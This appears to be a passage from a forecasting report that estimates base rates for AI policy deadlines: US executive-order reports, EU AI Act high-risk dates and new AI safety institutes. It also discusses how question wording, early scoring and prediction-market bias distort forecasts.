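Suppose an order gives an agency 90 days to write a report, and we want to forecast whether it will be public by day 90. The closest cases are six documents due under Trump's 2025 orders. None was published by its deadline. Three came from White House offices and were published within 1.2 times the planned duration. The other three, from the Commerce Department, its telecommunications agency and the Federal Trade Commission, were still unpublished at twice the planned duration.

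Combining the record of 0 in 6 with the on-time rate for other dated tasks in measures Trump signed (about 33%), weighted as ten cases, gives an estimate of 21%. Trump's advisers may have handed him the AI Action Plan a day before its publication, which would make the record 1 in 6. Counting the tasks in Biden's order in full would raise the 33% rate to 60%. With both changes, the estimate is 44%.

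| Public by | Chance | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Day 90 | 30% | 21% to 44% |
| Day 108 (1.2 times the plan) | 50% | 35% to 65% |
| Day 180 (twice the plan) | 60% | 40% to 75% |

The ranges in the last two rows are judgements, since the six documents are the only evidence for them. If day 90 passes without publication, the chance of publication by day 108 is 0.2 / 0.7, or 29%. If day 108 also passes, the chance of publication by day 180 is 0.1 / 0.5, or 20%. A report that is a little late is fairly likely to appear soon, but once it is three weeks late, it has probably run into a problem that will take months.

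If a report has to accuse a state or a company of something, its probability at day 90 should be below 30%. Halving the odds would give 18%, but the 30% already partly reflects this difficulty because three of the six documents had it, so about 20% to 25% is more reasonable.

A current task shows how much room there is for dispute. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October 2026, which started a 120-day window, and commissioned a report on AI risk from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. The window ends on 12 February 2027. The record gives no reason to think that 30 extra days help much, so 30% is a fair starting point for the report being published by then. The president is much more likely to have received some kind of answer by that date, but outsiders may never be able to check.

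### High-risk duties on 2 December 2027

The EU's duties for listed high-risk uses will begin on 2 December 2027 unless a new law changes that date. The formula for repeated events gives very different answers for two reference classes.

The EU has moved the AI Act's high-risk dates once in the 2.3 years since the Act entered into force. At that rate, the chance of another move in the remaining year is 34%. A wider reference class, the nine well-known digital regulations including the AI Act, gives a 7% chance. Together, those regulations spent about 13.5 years between entry into force and their main dates of application, counting the AI Act up to December 2026, and the EU postponed only the AI Act.

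Laws that the EU had already postponed once are a more relevant class, but there are only three earlier cases. The EU delayed the deforestation law a second time and gave makers of older medical devices more time, but it did not delay the MiFID II financial rules again. Combining this rate of 2 in 3 with the wider rate of 1 in 9, weighted as ten cases, gives a probability of 24%. If the medical devices extension does not count as a second delay, because it covered only older products, the probability is 16%.

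The duties therefore have about an 80% chance of starting on time, with a range of 66% to 93%. The three earlier laws came to mind because the EU had postponed them, which is a reason to distrust a much higher chance of delay. But CEN and CENELEC still have most of the standards to finish, and the EU gave late standards as a reason for the first delay.

This forecast depends mainly on whether the Commission proposes another delay, because normally only the Commission can propose EU legislation. The Digital Omnibus took eight months from proposal to entry into force, and the first delay to the deforestation law took less than three, from October to December 2024. The Commission could therefore propose a second AI Act postponement as late as September 2027. The probability that the date moves should rise well above half if the Commission proposes one, and fall to a few percent if it has not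 done so by October 2027.

An amendment could also keep the date but weaken the duties, as the Digital Omnibus did when it softened the rule on staff training. The chance that the duties start on time in their present form is therefore lower than 80%, perhaps 70%.

### A newly announced AI safety institute

Germany's institute adds an eleventh case to the ten bodies described earlier. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the country's National Security Council decided to create the institute on 8 June 2026. In early August, a ministry spokesperson reportedly confirmed that a "nucleus" of staff from two existing agencies was already working. The interval from decision to confirmation was two calendar months, close to the median for the other ten.

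Including Germany, there are 11 cases. Six opened within three months of the announcement, three took six to eight months, and the American and Indian bodies have no clear opening date. So between 6 and 8 of the 11 (55% to 73%) opened within three months. All 11 went ahead, because the list leaves out bodies that governments promised and then dropped, such as Australia's AI advisory body. Setting *p*, the probability that a promised body goes ahead, at 0.9 to allow for these lowers the range to 49% to 65%.

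Singapore and France only changed titles, so they are poor precedents if a new institute will need its own staff. In that case, the probability range becomes 40% to 60%.

| Event | Chance | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Opens within 3 months | 55% | 40% to 65% |
| Opens within 9 months | 85% | 74% to 90% |
| Publishes its own test results or guidance within 12 months | 50% | 36% to 72% |

For the last row, four of the ten older bodies published something within 12 months. The EU's office took 13 months, and India's tools were still in development after 14. The other four have no date and might also have published within 12 months. Germany's institute does not count yet because its first year has not ended.

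These figures apply only from the day a government commits to a particular body that can be set up without legislation. Pralle and colleagues trace the German decision to a statement that governments signed at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Germany took 27 months from that statement to start work, and Australia, which made its promise at the same summit, took about 25. If a government has signed a declaration but made no decision of its own, a forecaster should expect a wait of years and use a lower *p*.

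### How the wording changes the answer

The German case can produce four answers to what sounds like one question.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Has Germany decided to create an AI safety institute? | Yes, on 8 June 2026 |
| Is a team doing its work? | Yes, by early August |
| Has the government announced its opening? | Yes, on 31 August |
| Does it have long-term plans for staff, money and organisation? | No, as of 27 October |

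dpa-AFX reported in *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026) that the institute had begun work in Berlin without a photo call or fanfare. Eight weeks later, the government told the German parliament that it had no concrete plans for the institute's long-term development, which would proceed step by step (Bundestag, *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI*, 2026). A forecast that an institute would open by September was therefore correct, but a forecast of a permanent institute by then was not.

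Vague verbs in official texts cause similar trouble. In June 2026, the White House's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave a committee 30 days to "prioritize" the cyber defence of national security systems. Outsiders can't tell whether a committee has prioritised something, so the forecast question needs a visible result, such as a directive. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reported that the order also set a 60-day task for the Treasury, the National Security Agency and other bodies. An official later said the administration had finalised a framework under the order, which asks companies to let the government preview powerful models before release (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). That remark alone could resolve a question about whether the framework is "finalised",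 but a question about whether it is "published" needs the document.

The deadline for hiring auditors has a different flaw. It doesn't specify what counts as hiring or how many companies must do it. The question could require a signed contract by 31 December or only the choice of an auditor, and it could require this of one company or all six.

Forecasters need a rule for which date to count from. Trump's order on state AI laws is dated 11 December 2025, but the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal, printed it on 16 December. The order counts from its own date, so a 90-day task was due on 11 March. Counting from publication would have given 16 March. Five days can decide whether a task counts as late, since the AI Action Plan missed its deadline by only one.

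A good forecasting question specifies the document or event, the source that will settle it, and the last day that counts. It also specifies how it will be resolved if the agency issues a draft or only part of what it owes. Writing these rules before looking up base rates helps, because the wording determines which past cases belong in the reference class.

### How forecasters and markets have done

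On forecasting websites, many questions ask whether something will happen by a certain date. Scoring such questions too early makes forecasters look worse than they are. A question is settled as Yes as soon as the event happens, but as No only once the date passes, so at any moment the settled questions include too many that ended in Yes.

*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, 2025) simulated a forecaster who knew the exact probability of each of 100,000 events. Scoring the forecasts before all the deadlines had passed made the probabilities seem too low. The error disappeared once every deadline had passed.

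Lehmann then checked 435,259 real forecasts on 2,018 events from the forecasting site Metaculus. Only 35 of the events were scheduled to end after the data were collected in August 2024. One was whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026. Including those 35 raised the frequency of Yes outcomes by 1.47 percentage points relative to the forecasts. The remedy is to leave out every question whose deadline is still in the future, even if its answer is known, as Metaculus does in its public track record.

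A related bias changes the forecasts themselves, so dropping questions cannot remove it. Lehmann notes that a forecaster who wants points soon has a reason to exaggerate the chance of an early event, because a high forecast earns points as soon as the event happens, while a low one earns them only at the deadline.

Forecasts of AI events have been better than guessing but far from precise. Metaculus reports an average Brier score of 0.207 on its yes-or-no questions about AI, while always answering 50% would score 0.25. Forecasters did better on questions that asked for a point on a continuous scale. That is mildly encouraging for forecasting a range of dates instead of a single yes or no, although AI questions cover much more than government deadlines.

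Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens, have a different problem. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) compared market prices with outcomes by subject and by time left. Political prices sat too close to 50% at nearly all horizons. The study summarises the error with a slope *b*, where

log-odds of the event = *b* × log-odds implied by the price

A slope of 1 means the price matches the actual probability. For political contracts the slope ranged from 0.93 to 1.83, and a contract at 70 cents one week before settlement corresponded to a chance of about 83%. The same slope would turn a price of 15 cents into a chance of about 4%. Political contracts cover far more than government deadlines, so the correction is only a rough guide.

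According to the literature review in *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026), Page and Clemen found that the accuracy of market prices varies with both the price and the time left until settlement. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* found that traders overprice unlikely events at long horizons in every subject.

Market prices on unlikely, distant government deadlines are probably too high, partly because a trader's money is tied up until the contract settles. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026) estimates the resulting discount factor from contracts whose outcome is almost certain, and divides prices by it. Suppose a report has a 5% chance of appearing by a date a year away, and traders want a 4% discount for waiting. The "No" contract should be worth 95 cents but trades at about 91, so "Yes" trades at about 9 cents, nearly double the actual probability. The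 correction shrinks as the date approaches.

When forecasters test themselves or an AI model, including deadlines that have not yet passed can give away the answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a traveller from 2035 who asks whether people will find alien life before 2040. The answer must be yes, because nobody in 2035 could know yet that it was no. Similarly, if a test graded in December 2026 includes the question "Will the agency publish its report before March 2027?", the answer must be yes. Restricting the test to deadlines that have already passed solves this problem and the one Lehmann found.

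### Scoring and updating one's own discounts

For each announced date, a useful log records the day of the forecast, the exact question, the reference class, the base-rate probability and any adjusted probability. Scoring both probabilities shows whether the adjustments help. If the adjusted forecasts are no better after 20 or 30 dates, the forecaster should stop adjusting or adjust less.

For a single date, the Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the task is delivered on time and 0 if it is not. If 27% of tasks are on time, forecasting 27% for every date gives an average score of 0.20, while forecasting 100% gives 0.73.

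A forecast that covers several dates should get credit for being nearly right, and averaging the squared errors over all the dates is a simple way to do this. For example, the 12-month plan in the first table has a 27%, 54%, 68% and 81% chance of delivery by months 12, 18, 24 and 36. If the item arrives in month 17, the outcomes are 0, 1, 1 and 1, and the average squared error is 0.11. A forecaster who was certain of delivery by month 12 scores 0.25. The continuous ranked probability score, which Metaculus uses for continuous questions, applies the same idea to every possible value instead of four.

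A forecaster's score on only a few dates is mostly luck. If 20 tasks each have a 30% chance of being on time, six will be on time on average, but any number from two to ten would be unsurprising. Three surprises are therefore too few to justify changing the discount applied to announced dates.

The formula for combining a narrow class with a broad one also works well for updating the discount as new results come in, with the old discount replacing the broad rate. Suppose the forecaster starts with an on-time rate of 27% and gives it the weight of ten cases. Over the next year, 12 dates fall due and agencies meet five of them. The new rate is (5 + 2.7) / (12 + 10), or 35%.

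The same care about early scoring applies to *F*. To update *F*(1.5), the forecaster should use only items for which 1.5 times the planned duration has passed. A 12-month project announced in January 2026 should stay out of that count until July 2027, even if the agency finishes it in March. Otherwise quick projects enter the count before slow ones, and the forecaster will lower the discount just before the late projects come in.
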